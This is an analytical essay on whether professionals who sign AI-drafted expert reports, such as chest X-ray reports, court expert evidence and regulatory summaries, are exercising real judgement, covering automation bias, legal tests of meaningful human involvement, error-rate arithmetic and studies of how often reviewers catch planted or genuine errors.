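# Human review of expert reports drafted by AI: when a professional's sign-off is a real judgement

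## What a professional signs when AI has drafted the report

In an expert report, a qualified person sets out findings and an opinion on evidence so that somebody else can act on them. A family doctor uses a radiologist's description of a scan to choose a treatment, and a judge uses a surveyor's explanation of a cracked wall to decide who pays. Social workers assess parents for the family courts, and drug companies summarise animal studies for the regulator that decides whether a new compound may be tested in humans for the first time. The reader can seldom redo the work, so they act on the report largely because of who signed it.

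AI systems now draft some of these reports. A qualified person reads the draft, changes it or leaves it as it stands, and signs. The signature is supposed to be the safeguard, but it is one only if the person judged the content rather than just approving it, and nobody can tell which happened from the finished document.

### A chest X-ray report, step by step

In an invented case, a 67-year-old man has been coughing for a month, and his family doctor sends him for a chest X-ray. A radiographer takes the image. The source material for the report is that image, the doctor's referral note and any earlier X-rays and reports the hospital holds. Drafting software uses some or all of this. In a press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company Harrison.ai says its software analyses the current image alongside earlier images, the patient's history and previous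 reports, and that the radiologist reviews, edits and approves the draft.

The AI drafts a four-line report for this patient: the lungs are clear, the heart is of normal size, there is no pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and nothing has changed since the X-ray of two years ago. The radiologist opens the draft beside the image, perhaps alters a phrase, and clicks a button to sign off, which adopts the report as her own. The family doctor reads that the lungs are clear and tells the man to come back if the cough lasts, so nobody is now looking for any small nodule that might be half hidden behind his collarbone.

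Before signing the draft, the radiologist can check it, adopt it or overturn it. Checking means comparing the draft with the source material. She looks at the base of the left lung to see whether it really is clear, and searches the image for anything the draft leaves out. Adopting means taking the text as her own. Overturning means changing the draft's substance or replacing it, so fixing a comma does not count. Overturning a draft can be a mistake if the draft was right.

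A professional's review shows in the text of a report only when the professional changes the AI's draft. A radiologist who studies the image for two minutes and agrees with every line sends the family doctor an identical report to one who skims the draft's four lines and signs.

A review is substantive when the professional forms a judgement on the evidence and would change or reject a wrong draft. (The law has its own, more detailed tests of human involvement.) This definition covers the drafts the radiologist might have received as well as the one she did receive, so a correct report is very weak evidence that her review was substantive. If the software is right nineteen times in twenty, a reviewer who signs every draft without opening an image will still sign nineteen correct reports out of twenty.

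### How the software produces the text

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and estimating again. For reports that start from an image, developers commonly join the language model to a second network that turns the image into a long list of numbers, and they train the pair on many images and the reports radiologists wrote about them. Each word of the draft then depends on both the image and the words before it. The earlier words can have a strong influence. For example, "No pneumothorax" is a stock phrase in chest X-ray reports, so a model can produce it with little information from the image.

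Some products divide the work differently. HOPPR's Presto collects findings from image-reading models that the radiology practice has chosen and puts them into each radiologist's existing template. It went on sale in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). The draft has the same layout as the radiologist's past reports, which presumably makes it quicker to read but may also make the radiologist less likely to question it.

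Fluent wording from any of these systems is no sign of accuracy. Human wording gives some clue, because a trainee who is unsure about a shadow tends to write an awkward, hedged sentence, which a senior colleague notices. A language model can write smoothly whether or not the image supports what it writes. Developers' own measures often miss the difference. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* and note that many still score a draft by how closely its wording resembles a reference report, which cannot show whether the draft missed a critical lesion. In a 2025 English judgment on legal research with chatbots, quoted by the law firm Kennedys in *AI – the expectations for expert witnesses*, the senior High Court judge Dame Victoria Sharp similarly warned that their "coherent and plausible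 responses may turn out to be entirely incorrect".

An AI draft can make false or unsupported statements, which are errors of commission, or leave out something the report should contain, which is an error of omission. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. Eser and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda and for Weave, which makes drafting software, had the software summarise the laboratory and animal studies behind two past applications to begin human trials. The drafts described dose-response relationships where none existed and confused an onset of 7 hours with one of 11. They also always left out the dose formulation analysis that the rules of good laboratory practice require. The paper reports no "critical regulatory errors", which is hard to reconcile with its definition of the term, because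 that definition lists omitting this analysis as an example. The software used a model from 2024, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often current software makes them.

Automation bias and anchoring can both affect whether a reader finds such errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on a later judgement, even when the person believes they are judging afresh. Automation bias might lead the radiologist to skip the base of the left lung because the software has already called it clear. If she does look, anchoring can still sway her towards calling it clear, because she already knows the software's answer.

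### What the signature vouches for

A professional who signs an expert report traditionally vouches that she has examined the evidence, holds the opinion, and will answer for it. England's civil court rules put much of this in writing. As Kennedys summarise them, expert evidence should be the expert's own independent work, and she should give an objective opinion within her field and state the facts or assumptions behind it.

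When professionals wrote their own reports, they usually made these commitments together. A radiologist needed an opinion about the lungs to write "lungs clear", and she could hardly form one without looking at them. People cut corners before AI too, and an expert in a hurry could reuse paragraphs from last year's case, but someone still had to think about the patient before writing a sentence about him. An AI draft gives the radiologist the sentence before she has formed an opinion. She is still responsible for it, but she can sign it without examining the image.

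It also becomes less clear what it means to hold the opinion. A radiologist who reads "lungs clear" and nods does, in a way, believe it. But she believes it because she trusts the software, and the family doctor could have trusted the software without her.

People who advise court experts differ on how much AI may contribute to a report. Interviewed for *Why AI creates unsteady foundations for expert witnesses* (Williams, 2025), Martin Burns of RICS, the surveyors' professional body, said it was inappropriate to submit an AI-written report without going through it and making sure that it reflects the expert's personal and honest opinion. An expert could apparently meet that standard by sincerely agreeing with an opinion that first appeared in the AI's draft. In the same article, the barrister James McCreath is happy for experts to get a first draft of complicated factual material from AI,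 provided that they check the detail. Kennedys are stricter, and suggest that solicitors instruct experts to verify that they generated all the opinion in the report themselves, independently of AI. The judge Joanna Smith seems to share the worry behind that advice. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that, speaking to expert witnesses in November 2026, she named "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent" as part of the key risk.

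A radiologist who uses a drafting tool could not meet the Kennedys standard, because a chest X-ray report is almost entirely opinion about an image. Radiologists do not sign under the rules for court experts, and there may be good reasons to hold them to a different standard. But the two signatures then mean different things, and the family doctor who reads the report ought to know which kind he has. In a survey covered by AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*, 96% of patients thought they should be told about AI use in their imaging reports. Nearly two-thirds held both the radiologist and the AI tool accountable for incorrect results, although only the radiologist signs the report.

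Professionals have always signed text they did not write. Consultants in teaching hospitals sign reports drafted by trainees, and senior engineers sign juniors' calculations. Some of those signatures were surely rubber stamps too. But the trainee has looked at the X-ray, and after a few months the consultant knows what he tends to miss. She can ask why he called the lungs clear, and he may admit that he was unsure about one corner. A chatbot will also answer that question, but its answer is more generated text, and its fluency is no better as evidence than the draft's. If the consultant signs an AI draft without checking the X-ray herself, no doctor has examined it, whereas a trainee's report would have had at least the trainee's examination behind it.

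Drafting software has some advantages over a trainee. A hospital can test it on thousands of old X-rays before anyone relies on it, and it does not get tired. These are reasons to expect good drafts, but they do not make the radiologist's signature evidence that she looked at the X-ray.

### How widely professionals use AI drafts

The best-known figures on expert witnesses' use of AI come from the legal training company Bond Solon, which surveys expert witnesses every autumn with the *Law Society Gazette*. In September 2024, 9.3% of the 537 experts who responded had used AI in their expert witness work (Bond Solon, 2024). A year later the figure was 20%, or 106 of 525 (Bond Solon, 2025).

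The question covered any use of AI, and some respondents counted a Google search. Most of those who explained their answers had used AI for research, rephrasing or grammar. Only a handful described using it for drafting. One expert occasionally had ChatGPT draft paragraphs. Another produced basic reports from transcripts, but said this did not save much time. A third expert typed bullet points while talking to parents and let the software turn them into sentences. The share of respondents signing AI-drafted text in 2025 was therefore probably well below 20%, at least among those willing to say so. Respondents also chose to take part, so it is risky to apply the percentage to all expert witnesses in the UK, who number about 31,000 according to Hilborne (2026), in *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK*.

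A solicitor had asked one of Bond Solon's clients to accept an instruction that came with a draft expert report already generated by AI. Bond Solon also asked the 525 whether they would take such a case, and about 14% said they would. The side paying the expert supplies the draft, so the expert has to resist both the AI's first answer and that side's wishes.

Attitudes in 2026 look cautious. Berney-Edwards (2026), in *The admin behind the expertise*, describes a survey of 184 members of the Expert Witness Institute, most of whom welcomed tools that organise information but resisted anything that touches their professional judgement. Some experts have gone further. According to So, a social worker used Microsoft Copilot to help produce a parenting assessment for an English family court, and CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) describes an expert who used ChatGPT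 to help create his report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit.

Radiologists have already used drafting software on real patients at scale. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a study from Northwestern University in Chicago in which a model drafted X-ray reports within the normal workflow. The researchers compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists read with the model's help against as many read without it, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency*. It is harder to say how common this has become. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* cites a professional census with 2025 data, in which 75% of UK radiology departments have some form of AI. The census puts the use of AI for drafting reports at 26%, but that figure is for cancer centres.

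At least two drafting products are still waiting for authorisation in the United States. In June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Aidoc's chest X-ray drafting feature its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up a device's review. The feature would cover more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its device in November. The designation does not permit a company to sell a device for clinical use, and Harrison.ai's remains investigational. According to the company's release, 16% of breakthrough devices have won marketing authorisation.

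The Takeda and Weave trial shows why companies are interested in AI drafting for regulatory writing, though it gives no adoption rate. Eser and colleagues recorded 3.7 hours for a first draft from 18,870 pages of study reports, and 2.6 hours for another from 11,425 pages. Takeda's experienced writers estimated that each would take about 100 hours by hand. Neither AI draft went to the FDA. Eser and colleagues timed only the drafting, not the checking of each draft against the study reports.

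## What makes a review substantive

A radiologist may want to catch a wrong draft but be unable to. She may have no access to the earlier X-rays, be at the end of a long night shift, or work in a department where her corrections never reach the family doctor. Several scholars and regulators have tried to list what a reviewer needs. Their lists overlap a good deal but are less helpful on how much of each thing is enough.

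### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the outcome. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or her workplace routinely ignores what she does. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and how to fix it. For the chest X-ray, she would need the image, the earlier films and probably some idea of what the software tends to leave out. She has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can the boredom of watching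 over a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day while nothing happens. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk.

That last condition depends a lot on the employer as well as on the reviewer's character. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In theory, staff had the power and understanding to override the notices, but management wanted volume, and many staff processed notices without reviewing them properly.

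A signing professional may face a milder version of this. She usually both uses the drafting software and oversees it, so every minute she spends checking reduces the time the software saves her. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of situation a role conflict. Their example is a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness.

They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a hospital that gives a radiologist no time to look at the image reduces her moral responsibility for the report, though her signature may well leave her legally liable. People seem to feel something similar. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between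 themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured how participants felt, so it does not show which group would have prevented more crashes.

The account has a weakness as a test of a particular review. It requires the reviewer to have "sufficient" knowledge, by which Sterz and colleagues mean enough to achieve her objectives. To find out whether a radiologist knows enough, a hospital would therefore have to find out whether she catches wrong drafts, which is what it wanted the test to show. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different kinds of oversight. That seems fair. The four conditions are probably most useful as a list of possible causes to check after a review has failed.

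The EDPS adopts the four conditions but gives more of the responsibility to the employer, who has to provide time, training and the freedom to override the system without fear of consequences. It calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions and is not just a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Because both definitions depend on results, a hospital can judge a radiologist's oversight only by her record over many drafts, including some that were wrong.

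Rowena Rodrigues of Trilateral Research takes a stricter view in *No Walkovers*, a post on the British Institute of International and Comparative Law's blog written after a roundtable in June 2026. The post discusses human rights impact assessments, which are reports on how a company's activities, a technology or a law might affect people's rights. Rodrigues thinks it is too late to bring in the human when the AI's output is ready for review. The assessor should set the scope and criteria and challenge the AI at every stage, because AI may miss harms that nobody has documented, or people who leave few digital traces. Someone who reads only the finished draft will have trouble noticing these omissions.

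Rodrigues also asks for records of which tool and version the assessor used, who reviewed its findings, and whether they agreed and on what evidence. Periodic evaluations should then examine how often reviewers override the AI, the rates of false positives and false negatives, and complaints from the people affected. The post is one specialist's view, not an official BIICL standard, and it sets no pass marks.

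### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

Data protection law contains a binding test of human involvement, though for a fairly narrow purpose. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to put a human's name on the decision.

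In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator likewise said that a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a human merely rubber-stamps it. Green summarises both sets of guidance as requiring that the reviewer have the competence and authority to overrule the system, and weigh all the available information alongside its recommendation.

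The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because the agency could say that it decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

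A parent could rely on the SCHUFA case to argue that software made the decision if a social worker signs whatever it drafts and a family court draws strongly on the signed assessment. That argument might well fail, because SCHUFA concerned a number that one company passed to another. A judge who hears evidence from both sides plays a much more active part in the decision than a bank clerk applying a cut-off score.

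In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since early 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, which puts the regulators' word "meaningful" into statute without fully defining it. They also allow many more solely automated decisions than before, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, and these limits matter for medical reports.

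These rules protect individuals from decisions about themselves, so they could cover a parenting assessment or a medical report on a benefits claimant. They largely do not cover a surveyor's report on a cracked wall or a drug company's summary of animal studies.

### The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority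 and support.

Sterz and colleagues find it odd that Article 14 singles out automation bias, since people also get tired and have many other biases, such as anchoring, that the article doesn't mention. Even being aware of a bias may not help much. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the article's list covers understanding the system's output but not its input. This is a serious gap for expert reports, because the input is the source material, and a reviewer can hardly judge the draft without it.

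None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

Which date applies to an expert report, if either does, depends on the software used to draft it. Software that drafts X-ray reports and is regulated as a medical device under EU law would usually fall under the 2028 date. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement in the stand-alone category, which also includes some AI that helps courts research facts and law. Software that a surveyor uses to draft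 a report for one side in a building dispute does not obviously belong in that category. The Act also exempts some stand-alone systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, and a maker of drafting software might rely on that exemption.

The postponement did not affect other parts of the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that most transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026. One of them requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Few expert reports are published for that purpose. Whatever the system's risk level, employers must also still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the July regulation, they had to ensure that staff were AI-literate.

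An EU hospital that uses drafting software in December 2026 must support its radiologists' AI literacy and comply with the GDPR, but the AI Act does not yet require it to show that anyone can oversee the drafts. Professional duties, such as those set by court rules on expert evidence, also apply, regardless of the AI Act.

### Official guidance on checking AI medical notes

Many doctors already use AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to approve. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official English-language documents that bear on scribes, 13 of which address them directly. In those 13, checking by the clinician is the central safeguard, but what checking means varies between documents.

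The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants the clinician to confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner says the record software should flag text that nobody has reviewed and block its disclosure until somebody has. A leaflet for patients in Devon promises only that clinicians will always review the notes. The documents also differ on what the clinician should look for. An Australian safety agency warns of invented diagnoses and of "medication" becoming "mediation", while a Welsh health board warns of "does" becoming "does not".

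Few of the documents specify how long a careful review should take. The standards Atiku examines also don't specify whether the doctor should compare the note with her memory, the transcript, the audio recording or the patient's own account. A doctor who relies on memory at the end of a clinic may well miss an invented symptom that the recording would have exposed.

Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for the idea, shared by the documents, that the AI's text is only a draft until a clinician approves it, when it becomes a professional record. Atiku compares this to a legal fiction and does not accuse anyone of deceit. The worry is that if the check is rushed, approval changes who is responsible for the errors without removing any of them.

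Atiku coded all the documents alone and removed 344 of the 714 original codings on a second pass. That is a sign of care, but also of how much judgement the coding took. The study covers what official bodies wrote, so it cannot show how doctors actually check their notes.

### Counting the reports that are still wrong

A hospital can work out how many reports are wrong after review without first settling what "meaningful" means. It needs three quantities: the share of drafts that are wrong (*e*); the catch rate (*d*), here the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects; and the false overturn rate (*f*), the share of correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong.

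A report can be wrong after review in two ways. The draft may have been wrong and the reviewer missed it, which happens in a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all reports. Or the draft was right and the reviewer spoiled it, which happens in a share (1 − *e*)*f*. Adding them gives:

share of reports wrong after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a radiology department produces 1,000 drafts, of which 10% are wrong. Its radiologists fix 60% of the wrong drafts and introduce errors into 2% of the correct ones. (These numbers are invented.) They miss 40 wrong drafts and spoil 18 correct ones, which leaves 58 wrong reports. The review has lowered the error rate from 10% to 5.8%, a reduction of 42%.

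Now suppose the software improves until only 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the radiologists review as before. They fix 6 of the 10 wrong drafts but spoil about 20 of the 990 correct ones. About 24 reports are now wrong, compared with 10 without review. Review reduces the number of wrong reports only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers fix, and *f* is the share of correct drafts they spoil. With the values of *d* and *f* used here, more than about 3% of the drafts must be wrong for review to help. Better drafts can therefore make a useful review harmful, unless the reviewers also become more careful about what they change.

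The formula also shows why the override rate is a poor test of oversight. Green notes that some regulators' guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. Similarly, the EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. The officers might have been rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer would also agree 95% of the time if the system were wrong in 5% of cases.

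In the first example, the radiologists changed 78 of the 1,000 drafts, correcting 60 wrong ones and introducing errors into 18 correct ones. A much worse team that corrected 6% of the wrong drafts and introduced errors into 8% of the correct ones would also change 78, but it would leave 166 wrong reports instead of 58.

The formula counts every wrong report equally, so a team that fixes 60 wrong dates and misses 40 lung nodules scores the same as a team that catches 60 nodules and misses 40 wrong dates. A hospital could weight errors by the harm they do, but somebody has to choose the weights. The formula also treats each report as either right or wrong, though a draft may contain several errors. If a draft has three, and the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each, she catches all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A reviewer who finds most errors can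 therefore still sign many reports that contain at least one.

A person's *d* and *f* probably vary with the type of error, the time of day and how often the software has been right lately. A low final error rate also does not show that the software helps. If the same radiologists would get only 4% of reports wrong when writing from scratch, then 5.8% is worse. To estimate any of these numbers, the hospital needs a proper audit that independently establishes which drafts were wrong.

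### Green's objection, and the demand for evidence

Green doubts that human review does much good in practice. Of the 41 policies on government algorithms in Green's survey, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them rest on the assumption that people can tell a system's good output from its bad. Most of the research Green collects suggests that people are poor at this. They follow wrong advice and overrule right advice, and explanations can make them trust a system more even when it is wrong. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

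If Green is right, an oversight rule can do harm even when everyone obeys it. An agency that might have rejected a poor algorithm adopts it because a human will check the results, and the human takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green's example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A company that sells drafting software can shift blame in the same way, by advertising the quality of its drafts and pointing to the radiologist's signature when a draft is wrong.

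The evidence may not fully carry over to expert reports, because much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will offend again, which a judge cannot check at the time. A radiologist can look at the left lung, but this only helps if she does, and a full check may take nearly as long as writing the report herself. Green also repeats an old point about automation, that organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms people and then ask those same people to correct it. As the drafts improve relative to the radiologist, a larger share of her disagreements with them will be mistakes.

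The best reply to Green is largely Green's own proposal. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that people can oversee it and that decisions improve as a result. Until they do, the default assumption should be that the oversight does not work. Green does not want agencies to respond by removing the human and letting the algorithm run alone. Green suggests testing oversight in experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, followed by public review of the evidence and monitoring once the system is in use.

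Regulators could ask for much less than that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether the oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the radiologist has had training and can edit the draft, but a department could meet both conditions with a catch rate of zero. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standard measures of how well oversight performs.

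Evidence of this kind would not fully answer Green's critique, which argues that even perfect oversight would lend respectability to systems that nobody should use at all. That concern hardly seems to apply to a summary of animal studies. It is harder to dismiss for a parenting assessment, because a parent might reasonably object to software forming the first view of their family, however many of its mistakes the social worker catches.

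## How errors in a draft get past the reviewer

A radiologist who signs a draft that wrongly calls the left lung clear may have skipped that part of the image, or she may have looked at it and let the draft sway her.

Her department would have to respond differently in each case. More time could help a radiologist who skips parts of the image, but it might do little for one who looks at them and still agrees with the draft. Most experiments record only the reviewer's final report or decision, so they don't show why an error got through. The best clues come from what reviewers edited and, in a few studies of mammograms, from where they looked.

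### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether doctors correct faulty AI drafts before sending them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington took part. Each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 invented patient messages and edited them before "sending" them.

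Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors planted in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed something urgent. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

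Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts. The average doctor missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Five doctors addressed the child's ketoacidosis. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged.

From these figures, we can roughly divide the doctors who missed an error into two groups. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Some of them probably hardly read it, though others may have read it and agreed. Another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. They had read at least part of the text closely enough to want different wording, so a clinic that treated edits as proof of review would have accepted their reviews.

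Biro and colleagues judged the doctors by what they sent, so a doctor who "missed" an error may have noticed it and chosen to leave it in. A doctor might see the misspelled medicine and decide that the patient will understand it anyway, but it is much harder to believe that a doctor would knowingly leave in the ketoacidosis error.

After the task, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts had made the doctors less watchful, since people tend to check a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. They also mention workload and the tendency to read a plausible answer as confirming one's own. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other. No doctors answered the same messages without a draft, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis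 on their own.

Patient messages are also shorter and less formal than expert reports. A surveyor who expects a barrister to question her on every paragraph may well read a draft more carefully than a doctor clearing an inbox. But her report might run to forty pages, which gives her many more places to miss an error.

Doctors in real clinics seem more suspicious of drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. This is only mildly reassuring, because several of Biro's doctors edited a faulty draft and still sent the error.

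### Catch rates in other studies

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected every published figure they could find on how often people catch omissions in medical text, along with some on other errors. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. The figures range from about 25% to 92%, with the doctors Biro studied at the bottom.

The highest figures come from tests closer to proofreading. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in full emergency radiology reports and compared how well radiologists and language models found them. Some of the errors were missing words, which a radiologist can often find without the image because the sentence no longer makes sense. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a similar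 test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 radiology reports, with errors that included spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, came closer to the review of a real AI draft by using errors that a language model happened to make, rather than planted ones. The model summarised medical consultations and hospital stays. Three clinicians read each summary beside its source, highlighted important content that the summary lacked, and edited the text. The figures below are from the 38 reviews in which the clinicians had no software to help them find errors.

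| Readers and material | Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors, AI replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | Two factual errors, two omissions | 25–35% of doctors caught each error |
| 3 clinicians, AI summaries beside their source (Bedi and colleagues) | Omissions | 50% on average; 20%, 63% and 70% by reader |
| The same 3 clinicians | Unsupported sentences | 47% removed or rewritten |
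| 12 radiologists, emergency radiology reports (Shen and colleagues) | Missing words | 62% on average; 42–92% by reader |
| Radiologists, 200 radiology reports (Gertz and colleagues) | Omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, wrong side | 89% for senior radiologists, 80% for other radiologists and trainees |

The 50% catch rate in the Bedi study is less reliable than it looks. The three clinicians co-wrote the paper, and the rate depends on a list of "true" omissions that another language model supplied. The clinicians highlighted about 33 source sentences per review, but only 15% of those were on the list. They may have marked a lot of trivia, or the list may have been too narrow.

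Radiologists who check reports for errors seem to raise few false alarms. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged only 3 errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. But in reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged 4.2 on average, so they found at most 60% to 84% of them. They also graded 71% of the false statements they found as clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter. A busy radiologist might notice such a statement and leave it in the report.

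Readers did better than Biro's doctors when they knew they were searching for errors or when the errors were visible in the wording itself. A professional who signs drafts at work usually has neither advantage. The tasks differ in too many other ways to prove that these advantages explain the gap, but I expect professionals who sign drafts to perform more like Biro's doctors than like proofreaders.

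The invented radiology department in the previous section fixed 60 of its 100 wrong drafts, so 40 went out wrong. If its radiologists had caught errors only as often as Biro's doctors did, about 67 would have gone out wrong.

### Why omissions should be harder to catch

A reviewer checks a statement in a draft by finding the passage or the part of the image that should support it and comparing the two. She can work down the page and is finished when she reaches the end. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so to find one she has to go through the source material, decide what matters in it, and see whether the draft contains it.

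A lawyer reviewing a legal document drafted by AI can look up a citation to see whether the case exists. But if the draft leaves out a controlling precedent, nothing in it points to the omission, and Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot fulfil a lawyer's duty to check it, "even in principle".

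The argument applies to the man with the cough. The draft report on his X-ray omits the area behind the collarbone, so the radiologist can compare every line with the image, agree with all of them, and still miss the nodule there. To rule out such an omission, she must search the whole image, which is most of the work of reporting it. The source material can also be far longer than the draft, as it was for the Takeda summaries.

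But Williams's conclusion is too strong, because a reviewer who knows what such a report must contain can find some omissions by reading only the draft. For example, a regulatory writer with a checklist of required contents could notice that the Takeda drafts lacked the dose formulation analysis without opening the studies. Williams's argument does hold for facts that matter only in a particular case, such as a nodule or an odd result in one group of rats.

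Experiments on people have not clearly confirmed that reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. In the Bedi study, clinicians found 50% of omissions and dealt with 47% of unsupported sentences. AI checkers do far worse on omissions than on false statements, which matters for the design of the review step.

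Neither study is a strong test. Biro and colleagues used two errors of each kind, so they could have detected only a very large difference. Their omissions were also easy to find, because the warning signs were apparently in the patient's own message, and a doctor could redo the work by reading a few lines and asking what could be wrong with the child. The outdated vaccine advice was unusually hard to catch for a factual error, because a doctor could spot it only if she knew the current guidance. Bedi's clinicians were told to look for missing content, and their sources averaged 52 sentences for a consultation and 115 for a hospital stay.

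So the argument and the experiments are compatible. When the source is short, a reviewer can search all of it, so omissions may be no harder to catch than false statements. I expect omissions to become harder to catch than false statements as the source gets longer, but none of these studies varied the source's length.

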